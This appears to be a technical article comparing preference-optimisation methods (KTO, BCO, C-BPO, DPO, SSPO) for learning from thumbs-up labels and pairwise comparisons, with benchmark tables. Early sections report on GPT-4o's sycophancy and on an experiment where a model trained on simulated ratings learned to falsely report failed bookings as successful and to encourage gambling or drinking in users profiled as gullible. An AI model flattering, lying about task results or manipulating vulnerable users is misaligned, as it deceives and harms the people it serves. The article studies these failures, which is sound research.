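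The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of these changes. The case is therefore good evidence that clicks can contribute to sycophancy in a major product, but it doesn't show how much they contributed, or whether the cause was that users chose when to click. If most people enjoy agreement, a model trained on everyone's opinion would also learn to flatter, and correcting for click rates wouldn't prevent that.

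The tests before launch had a related weakness. They relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training, so they could easily miss flaws in that feedback. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, and the results, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model anyway. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

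### KTO with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. To imitate people who click only when they feel strongly, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations good and the worst-rated sixteenth bad. They repeated the cycle of conversation and training several times.

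In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users with problems such as gambling or drinking gave high ratings to a chatbot therapist that encouraged these habits, and the model learned to encourage them.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users easy to influence. A profile in the prompt described these users as gullible and the others as independent. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users but behaved appropriately with the rest.

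Ratings from the other 98% couldn't override theirs, because the prompt included the user's profile and the model could learn a different response to each kind of user. Selecting extreme ratings can also give a small group more influence. If the good examples are the top-rated sixteenth of all conversations, and every conversation with the 2% is among them, that group supplies 32% of the good examples. Reweighting by prompt wouldn't help, because the misleading labels all belong to prompts from users who really do give high ratings to harmful answers.

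Adding safety data didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Removing conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful often worked better. In the booking scenario, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking.

These experiments show that KTO can learn such behaviours, but they don't measure how often it would with real people. The booking tool always failed, and Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward the behaviours. The cause was probably the feedback rather than KTO's loss, since fine-tuning on only the best-rated conversations had similar results, though less reliably. BCO would be open to the same problem, because its loss also makes completions labelled good more likely.

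### Treating unlabelled text as a mixture

Treating a missing click as a thumbs-down labels many acceptable answers as bad. Ma and colleagues face the same problem when they personalise a model using other people's texts as bad examples, because some of those texts are close to what the target user would have written. C-BPO, their variant of BCO, treats other people's texts as unlabelled instead.

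It assumes that a share α of the other texts resembles the target user's own and that the rest are truly bad for this purpose. Write T for the target user's texts, O for the others and B for the truly bad ones among them. If ℓ⁻ is the loss on a text when its label is bad, the average over the other texts is

$$\mathbb{E}_O[\ell^-]=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_T[\ell^-]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_B[\ell^-]$$

The average over B is the only term in the equation that we can't calculate directly, so we solve for it. Suppose α is 0.4 and, if treated as bad examples, the other texts have an average loss of 0.60 and the user's own texts have an average loss of 0.90. The average loss of the truly bad texts is then (0.60 − 0.4 × 0.90)/0.6 = 0.40, which we can calculate without identifying which texts they are.

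With ℓ⁺ for the loss on a text whose label is good, the C-BPO loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_T[\ell^+]+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\Big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_O[\ell^-]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_T[\ell^-]\Big)$$

The maximum is there because a flexible model can otherwise drive the estimated loss below zero and overfit.

To estimate α, Ma and colleagues train a small classifier on text embeddings to tell the target user's texts from the others. They divide its average score on the other texts by its average score on texts by the target user that were held out of training. If those averages are 0.3 and 0.8, α is 0.375.

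With unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier, the correction wouldn't change which texts rank highest, so any practical benefit must come from the limits of real models and data. For example, at an α of 0.4, the ideal score of a phrase twice as common in the user's texts as in the others would rise from 0.69 to 1.79. The score of a phrase half as common would fall from −0.69 to −0.98, and the score of an equally common phrase would stay at zero.

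Judging from the loss, this could happen in two ways. One is extra training on the user's own texts. When α is 0.5 and the maximum is above zero, the terms for these texts sum to minus their reward relative to δ, which gives the same gradient as ordinary fine-tuning, scaled by β. The other is that training stops pushing down other people's texts quite early. With α at 0.4, the second part of the loss reaches zero once the user's texts are about 0.64 above the reference point and the others 0.64 below it. BCO would keep pushing the two groups apart, at a falling rate.

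Ma and colleagues also tested C-BPO in their experiment comparing BCO with KTO. The table gives the word overlap between each method's output and what the user wrote, for five writing tasks. CoPE trains with DPO on pairs of a user's text and a generated alternative.

| Task | Fine-tuning on own texts | CoPE | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
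| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.335 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.278 | 0.281 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.205 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

C-BPO also scored highest on four of the five tasks under a second measure, which accounts for word order, and was just behind CoPE on the fifth, Reddit posts. Its lead over BCO is modest but consistent. Since it also beat fine-tuning on every task, the extra training on the user's own texts is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

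Another experiment supports the idea that training suffers when some of the "bad" texts are acceptable. When Ma and colleagues took the "bad" texts from users who wrote very similarly to the target user, KTO and BCO did much worse than with randomly chosen users. C-BPO still improved on fine-tuning, and it worked best with a higher α for similar users than for dissimilar ones. BCO also considerably lowered the probability of the similar users' texts, while C-BPO lowered it less.

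A service could apply the same correction to clicks by treating thumbs-up as good and silence as unlabelled. In the first example, 5,400 of the 9,320 unrated answers pleased the user, so α would be 0.58. But the correction assumes that the known good examples are a random sample of all good ones. This is false in the egg example, where cheerful answers make up 79% of the thumbs-up but only 43% of the answers that pleased someone. C-BPO would allow for the good answers among the unrated ones, but the model would still learn to prefer the cheerful style.

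### BCO without real clicks

Jung and colleagues tested BCO on data in which every completion already had a rating or a place in a ranking, so their results don't show the effect of users choosing which completions to label. They had no real-world benchmark for this, and the later studies described here don't supply one. Han and colleagues had real users' reactions but trained a separate reward model. Williams and colleagues used KTO with simulated users, and Ma and colleagues tested BCO on people's writing instead of their clicks.

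Besides real clicks, such a benchmark would need independent judgements of a random sample of unrated answers. If the test set contained only rated answers, a model that had learned to attract clicks would look like one that had learned to write better answers.

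## Binary labels compared with pairs

A developer who hasn't collected any feedback yet can ask for either format. A preference pair shows which of two answers to the same prompt is better, but not whether either is good. Binary labels mark each answer as good or bad without ranking answers that share a label.

Suppose four answers to a prompt are worth 9, 7, 4 and 2 out of 10, and users click thumbs-up on anything above 5. The 9 and the 7 both get a thumbs-up, so only a comparison can show that the 9 is better. Labels can show that the 4 and the 2 are both poor. Comparing those two only shows that the 4 is better, and DPO would start by making the 4 more probable.

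### What a comparison is worth

The main argument for pairs is that they can distinguish between two good answers. Labels do this badly because the precision of an estimate from yes-or-no responses depends on p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a yes. That product is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.02 when p is 98%, because almost every response is the same.

Assume that the chance of a thumbs-up is the sigmoid of an answer's reward above the users' cut-off, and that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same rewards. The last column gives the number of labels *each* answer needs to measure the difference between the two as precisely as one comparison does:

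| Rewards above the cut-off | Chance of a thumbs-up | Chance that the better answer wins a comparison | Labels on each answer per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 62% and 38% | 73% | 1.7 |
| 2 and 1 | 88% and 73% | 73% | 2.9 |
| 4 and 3 | 98% and 95% | 73% | 15.5 |

In the last row, one comparison is worth 31 labels. Pairs should therefore become more valuable as a model improves and most of its answers become acceptable.

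Binary labels can be much cheaper than comparisons, however. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that an expert comparison takes 5 to 10 minutes and costs $10 to $30. Clicks cost the service almost nothing, so 31 clicks may well be better value than one comparison, provided they aren't too biased.

Comparisons also cancel differences in strictness between users. A strict user's thumbs-down and a lenient user's thumbs-up may go to equally good answers, but when one person compares two answers, their strictness affects both equally.

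The best argument for binary labels is that they can show when both answers are bad, or both good. In theory, the learner wouldn't need this information if the comparisons covered everything the model might write, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the optimal model unchanged. With only two answers, their order doesn't determine whether both should become less probable, as with the two mediocre answers.

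### BCO and DPO on the same pairs

Jung and colleagues compared the methods on four models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. After fine-tuning each model, they trained it with each method, using three random seeds. They used GPT-4o to judge the models' outputs against the chosen completions in the test set.

On UltraFeedback and Capybara, BCO performed about as well as DPO in most cases. Its average win rate was higher for the two larger models on UltraFeedback, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. KTO and plain BCE both improved on supervised fine-tuning but mostly fell short of DPO.

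In these experiments, BCO's labels came from splitting the pairs used for DPO, so they added no independent judgement of whether an answer was good. Splitting also removed the record of which answers belonged together. The near-tie therefore shows that losing this record made little difference to the results on these datasets, but not that thumbs-up clicks are as informative as comparisons.

The number of training steps may also have differed. Splitting the pairs doubles the number of records, so with the same batch size, BCO would update the model twice as often as DPO. Jung and colleagues say they kept the settings the same apart from the number of epochs, but they don't give the batch size for preference training.

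### BCO's lead on HelpSteer2

On HelpSteer2, BCO had a higher win rate than DPO with all four models, while KTO did so only with the two smaller ones. The binary labels came from ratings, so they reflected each completion's absolute quality.

This may explain BCO's lead. In almost a quarter of the pairs, both answers were labelled bad. BCO could lower both, while DPO initially raised the better one. Training BCO on the same pairs, with the better answer always labelled good, would test this explanation. If BCO's lead disappeared, the level was responsible. Jung and colleagues didn't report such a test.

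The comparison was uneven in several ways:

- Jung and colleagues removed pairs with equal scores, which DPO can't use but BCO and KTO could have.
- Oversampling gave BCO about 17,700 examples per epoch, while DPO had 7,221 pairs. With equal batch sizes, BCO would have made about 2.5 times as many updates.
- KTO may have had its loss weight on the wrong class. The learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ was also a twenty-fifth of the starting value that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO.

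The result is reasonable evidence that a developer with ratings can train on binary labels without losing quality. It is weaker evidence that binary labels are better, and it provides little evidence about KTO.

### Three public benchmarks

Jung and colleagues also used HelpSteer2 to train two models already tuned to follow instructions. They added NCA and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), two methods that learn from several answers to a prompt. IPO trains on pairs but pushes the gap between the two implicit rewards toward a fixed size, whereas DPO keeps pushing it wider. MT-Bench, one of the three benchmarks, has 80 two-turn questions, and a judge model scores the answers out of 10.

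| Model and training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.9 (24.9–28.9) |
| with DPO | 8.17 ± 0.10 | 26.0 ± 0.5 | 29.5 (27.2–31.4) |
| with IPO | 8.19 ± 0.05 | 30.3 ± 0.8 | 20.4 (18.5–22.3) |
| with KTO | 8.24 ± 0.10 | 23.4 ± 0.8 | 27.8 (26.0–29.9) |
| with NCA | 8.32 ± 0.14 | 25.6 ± 0.2 | 29.6 (27.3–31.6) |
| with BCO | 8.32 ± 0.10 | 28.6 ± 0.2 | 31.4 (29.3–33.6) |
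| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.43 | 31.4 | 47.7 (45.3–50.0) |
| with DPO | 8.40 ± 0.10 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 47.8 (45.3–50.3) |
| with IPO | 8.48 ± 0.14 | 33.0 ± 1.5 | 50.2 (47.6–52.5) |
| with KTO | 8.30 ± 0.07 | 28.3 ± 0.7 | 47.8 (45.9–50.4) |
| with NCA | 8.45 ± 0.16 | 30.2 ± 0.7 | 49.0 (46.3–51.3) |
| with BCO | 8.59 ± 0.04 | 30.5 ± 0.5 | 50.6 (48.5–52.8) |

The ± values are standard deviations over three training runs, and the ranges for Arena-Hard are confidence intervals.

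BCO has the highest score on Arena-Hard for both models. On MT-Bench, it leads for Qwen and ties with NCA for Llama. Most of the gaps are small, and the Arena-Hard intervals for BCO and DPO overlap for both models. The clearest difference between BCO and DPO is on AlpacaEval with Llama, where BCO scores 2.6 points higher. That gap is several times the variation between runs, but the standard deviations don't reflect how much the scores depend on the benchmark's choice of prompts.

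IPO scored highest on AlpacaEval for both models. With Llama, however, it shortened Arena-Hard answers from 830 tokens to 432 and scored well below the starting model on that benchmark. With Qwen, it was the only method to improve on the starting model's AlpacaEval score, and it nearly matched BCO on Arena-Hard. The table therefore supports BCO as an alternative to DPO, but not the broader claim that binary training beats pairwise training.

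### KTO and DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7 to 30 billion. When supervised fine-tuning came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without it, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, though the difference was significant only at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

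Some of that lead arises because DPO does poorly when it starts from a model without fine-tuning. The DPO models' answers became much longer and sometimes contained entire invented conversations, whereas the average length stayed about the same with KTO. The learning rate probably didn't favour KTO, because these experiments used DPO's usual value.

Standard KTO still trains on both members of every pair. To remove the pairing completely, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept just one completion per prompt. With Zephyr-β-SFT and UltraFeedback, this halved the data:

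| Training | GSM8K (maths) | BigBench-Hard (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, both completions | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one completion per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with a logarithmic loss, both completions | 42.5 | 43.2 |

KTO still scored well above DPO with half the completions and no pairs. But in the last row, where KTO uses the same logarithm as DPO and BCO, it scored about the same as DPO. This suggests that KTO's lead came from the shape of its loss function rather than the data format.

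The test was repeated with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, where keeping one completion per prompt reduced the data by 72%. KTO's win rate on this smaller set was 63.1%, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data, 60.0% for DPO and 52.5% before training. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±3.7 points, so KTO's lead over DPO with one completion per prompt could easily be due to chance. These labels still came from rankings, so "good" meant better than another answer to the same prompt.

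Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested an even simpler method. They adapted PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train on a fixed set of completions, with a reward of +1 for every chosen completion and −1 for every rejected one. This method matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, though it was sensitive to its settings. Binary labels can therefore work well with more than one loss.

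"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends KTO for data that is naturally binary, especially if one label is more common than the other. For pairs, it predicts that DPO will do better when the preferences are consistent, and KTO when they are noisy or contradictory.

They support this with a theorem about conflicting preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and β is 0.1. DPO's optimal model multiplies the reference model's ratio of A to B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model wrote B 100 times as often as A, the DPO model would still write B more often, although most people prefer A. KTO's update moves the model towards A, and Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO has a better worst case than DPO.

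The two methods differ less than this suggests, because DPO also moves towards A. DPO stops at a factor of 58 because its objective penalises moving away from the reference model, while KTO has no such stopping point for a majority of this kind. Whether stopping is a fault depends on whether a 60% majority should fully determine the model's preference.

### Comparisons by other groups

Lee and colleagues used KTO and DPO as baselines for a method of their own, so they had no stake in which of the two did better. They trained models on 1% or 10% of three preference datasets and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

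| Data | Starting model | DPO, 1% | KTO, 1% | DPO, 10% | KTO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.0 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.1 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Medical | Meerkat-7B | 8.7 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Medical | Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical | 2.6 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 14.2 |
| Business | Mistral-7B-Business | 15.0 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
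| Business | Finance-Llama-8B | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

KTO is ahead in nine of the twelve comparisons. Many of the gaps are under a point and the table has no error ranges, but the larger leads with the Llama models are harder to attribute to chance. On the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, the two methods have the same uncorrected win rates.

Jung and colleagues found a near-tie between BCO and pairwise training, but BCO has done less well in other groups' experiments. It scored 2.1 to 8.8 points below DPO in Chen, Liu and colleagues' four comparisons, and slightly below a DPO-based method in Ma and colleagues' writing tasks, although the two methods there used different "bad" texts. Both groups were proposing their own methods, and neither study focused mainly on BCO's performance. Even so, their results weaken the case for treating the near-tie as the general rule.

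All of these BCO results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. KTO has been tested on models with up to 30 billion, but its loss curve and reference point differ too much from BCO's for those results to show how BCO would perform on larger models.

### When DPO's result depends on sampling

Pairwise training can look safer than binary training because the prompt-only term cancels. But it has its own dependence on sampling, which remains even with unlimited data. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that DPO's solution is the same for every way of sampling the answers if, and only if, people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. (This isn't the group behind NCA.)

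Take one prompt with a fixed set of possible answers. Let μ_j be the share of sampled answers that are answer j, and P_ij the share of people who prefer answer i to answer j. If an unrestricted model minimises the DPO loss, its implicit rewards satisfy this equation for every answer i:

$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)=\sum_j \mu_j\,P_{ij}$$

The left side is the share of answer i's comparisons that the model predicts it will win, and the right side is the share it actually wins. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, some set of rewards makes the prediction correct for every pair, so those rewards satisfy the equation whatever the sampling shares are. Otherwise, the model's errors on some pairs have to offset its errors on others, and the sampling shares determine how much each error counts.

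The converse has a short proof. If the solution didn't depend on sampling, it would stay the same even when nearly all comparisons were between the same two answers. The model would then have to predict the preference between those two correctly. Since any two answers could be chosen, it would have to predict every pair correctly, which is only possible if preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

Real preferences rarely do. Even if every individual follows the model, a population with different tastes generally doesn't.

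### A third answer that reverses a ranking

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups of users and three answers:

| Answer | Reward for group A | Reward for group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Answers 1 and 2 are equally common in the data. DPO ranks answer 2 above answer 1 when answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but reverses that order when answer 3 makes up 4%, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

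This happens because answer 1 does better than answer 2 against answer 3, winning 57.5% of comparisons rather than 52.0%. Against answer 2, answer 1 wins 49.8% of comparisons, because nearly everyone in group A chooses answer 1 and nearly everyone in group B chooses answer 2. Answer 2 therefore ranks first when the data consists almost entirely of these two answers, but answer 1 overtakes it when answer 3 reaches about 3.7% of the samples.

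DPO's margin between the two answers is very small near that point, so the reversal would hardly change what the model writes. The larger problem appears when all three answers are equally common. Answer 1 then wins 53.6% of its comparisons with the other two and answer 2 wins 51.1%, even though answer 2 has the higher average reward.

Shirali and colleagues also looked for this sensitivity in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for three political groups and ranked the four possible responses by how often each would win comparisons, which is the order DPO learns. Moving a fifth of the sampling weight changed which response came first. The disagreement between groups was real, although the data were survey responses rather than model completions.

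Binary labels made by splitting pairs have the same weakness, because an answer's share of good labels is then its share of wins. Labels that people give to single answers don't depend on a third answer in this way, but they do depend on the cut-off. Suppose the chance of a thumbs-up is the sigmoid of the reward minus the cut-off:

| Answer | Thumbs-up, cut-off at 4 | Thumbs-up, cut-off at 5 |
|---|---|---|
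| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 2 | 52% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 27% |

Raising the cut-off by one point reverses the order of answers 1 and 2. With the cut-off at 4, their thumbs-up rates equal their win rates against answer 3, which both groups value at 4. A thumbs-up works like a comparison with an imaginary answer valued at the cut-off. A developer can usually choose which answers to compare, but not the standard users have in mind when they click.

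Repeated training can amplify the effect of sampling. Chen and colleagues analyse a process in which each version of a model generates some of the answers for the next round of comparisons. Suppose 75% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 75% prefer 3 to 1. With β at 0.1 and a fixed reference model that gives all three equal probability, their condition implies that DPO never converges if the current model supplies more than about 17% of the sampled answers. The model's most likely answer keeps rotating among the three. Thumbs-up rates can't form such a cycle because each answer has only one rate, so they also can't record a cycle that exists in people's preferences.

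### Training on both formats

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists a paired version of BCO, `bco_pair`, which treats the chosen completion as good and the rejected one as bad. For unpaired data, the documentation recommends the separate BCO trainer.

The same trainer can combine several losses. The documentation's example is Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), a method for improving reasoning in multimodal models, which process images as well as text. MPO adds the DPO loss with a weight of 0.8, the BCO loss with a weight of 0.2, and the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen completion with a weight of 1.0. DPO is meant to teach the model which answer is better, and BCO how good each answer is.

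These weights don't show how much each loss contributes. At the start of training, with β at 0.1, the gradient that raises the chosen completion's log-probability has a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04 from DPO and 0.01 from BCO. Fine-tuning adds 1.0, far more than either, if the program sums its loss over tokens. If the program averages over tokens instead, fine-tuning adds only 0.005 for a 200-token completion.

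BCO also has no completely fixed level to compare rewards against if δ moves with them. When every reward in the dataset then falls by the same amount, neither the BCO loss nor the DPO loss changes, so only the fine-tuning term counteracts the fall. BCO compares each completion with the rest of the dataset, while DPO compares it only with its partner. The documentation gives no results that isolate the effect of this broader comparison.

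Lee and colleagues combine the formats differently in Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), which uses a few preference pairs and many unlabelled answers:

1. The model learns from the pairs to give chosen answers a higher reward than rejected ones. The reward is the answer's log-probability divided by its length, so SSPO doesn't need a reference model.
2. SSPO estimates how the rewards of chosen and rejected answers are distributed, and finds the cut-off that would misclassify the fewest.
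3. It labels each unpaired answer good if its reward is above the cut-off and bad otherwise.
4. It trains on both kinds of data, starting with the pairs and gradually giving more weight to the labels it has assigned.

The cut-off plays the same part as BCO's reference point.

SSPO raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected AlpacaEval score to 30.0 using 6,113 pairs from UltraFeedback and 20,786 unpaired answers from UltraChat, a set of generated conversations. DPO and KTO, trained on the pairs alone, reached 18.0 and 18.8. With 611 pairs, SSPO reached 26.7. For Llama-3-8B with the larger set of pairs, SSPO scored 20.7, DPO 13.0 and KTO 16.7.

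These are large gains, but SSPO used many more answers for training than the methods it was compared with, and the model may only have learned to imitate good text. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the trained model explains how to sew on a button in numbered steps, much like an answer in UltraChat.

Their toy experiment raises the same doubt. Half of the paired labels were deliberately wrong, so on average they gave no information about which answer was preferred. With ten pairs, SSPO still chose the preferred answer 76% of the time, compared with 57% for DPO. Some of this could be luck, given so few pairs, but the rest must have come from the unpaired answers or the model's initial tendencies.

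SSPO generates its binary labels instead of collecting them from people. A service that records clicks could use those in place of the generated labels in step 3, and use a small set of comparisons to check the cut-off. This seems a sensible way to combine cheap labels with precise ones, but it needs testing, because clicks have the selection problems that SSPO's unlabelled answers avoid.

### Maths and code

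Some tasks have binary labels by nature. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. These labels don't depend on when users choose to give feedback or on how good a response must be for each user to approve it.

Training on pairs wastes some of this data because each pair needs a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem. Suppose a model makes eight independent attempts at each problem. If it succeeds 90% of the time, all eight are correct on 43% of problems. If it succeeds 5% of the time, all eight are incorrect on 66%. DPO can't form a pair in either case, while a binary method can use every attempt. But a problem with only incorrect attempts doesn't show the model what a correct one looks like, and too many such problems bring back the mismatch between the prompts for good and bad completions.

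Correctness also removes a theoretical obstacle to binary training, the variation in β log Z(x) that normally rules out a single cut-off for every prompt. Let the reward be 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. Z(x) is then an average of values that are either 1 or e^(1/β), so β log Z(x) always lies between 0 and 1 if the reference model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Subtracting it leaves every correct answer above zero and every wrong one below. With β at 0.1:

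| Reference model's success rate | β log Z(x) | Implicit reward, correct | Implicit reward, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.69 | −0.31 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.23 | −0.77 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

Zero is therefore a safe dividing line for every problem, which suggests that plain BCE may suit these tasks better than it suits chat. BCO's moving line, δ, could do harm. If most of the data came from problems with a 90% success rate, δ would be about −0.49 at the optimal model. A wrong answer to the hardest problem in the table, with a reward of −0.31, would then count as good. This argument applies to the optimal model, which BCE doesn't exactly target, so it needs to be tested by experiment.

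The existing experiments come close to testing binary labels on checked answers, but none does so directly. The NCA experiments with reasoning solutions used pairs, and KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K came from training on general feedback, not on solutions marked correct or incorrect. Jung and colleagues tested BCO only on conversational data, so its performance on checked answers is unknown.

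A checker can also be wrong. A solution may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and code with a bug may pass a weak set of tests. Binary training would then reinforce the error, and so would DPO if the flawed solution were the preferred one in its pair. A person comparing two solutions that both passed could still prefer the one with sound reasoning, so comparisons remain useful even where correctness is easy to check.
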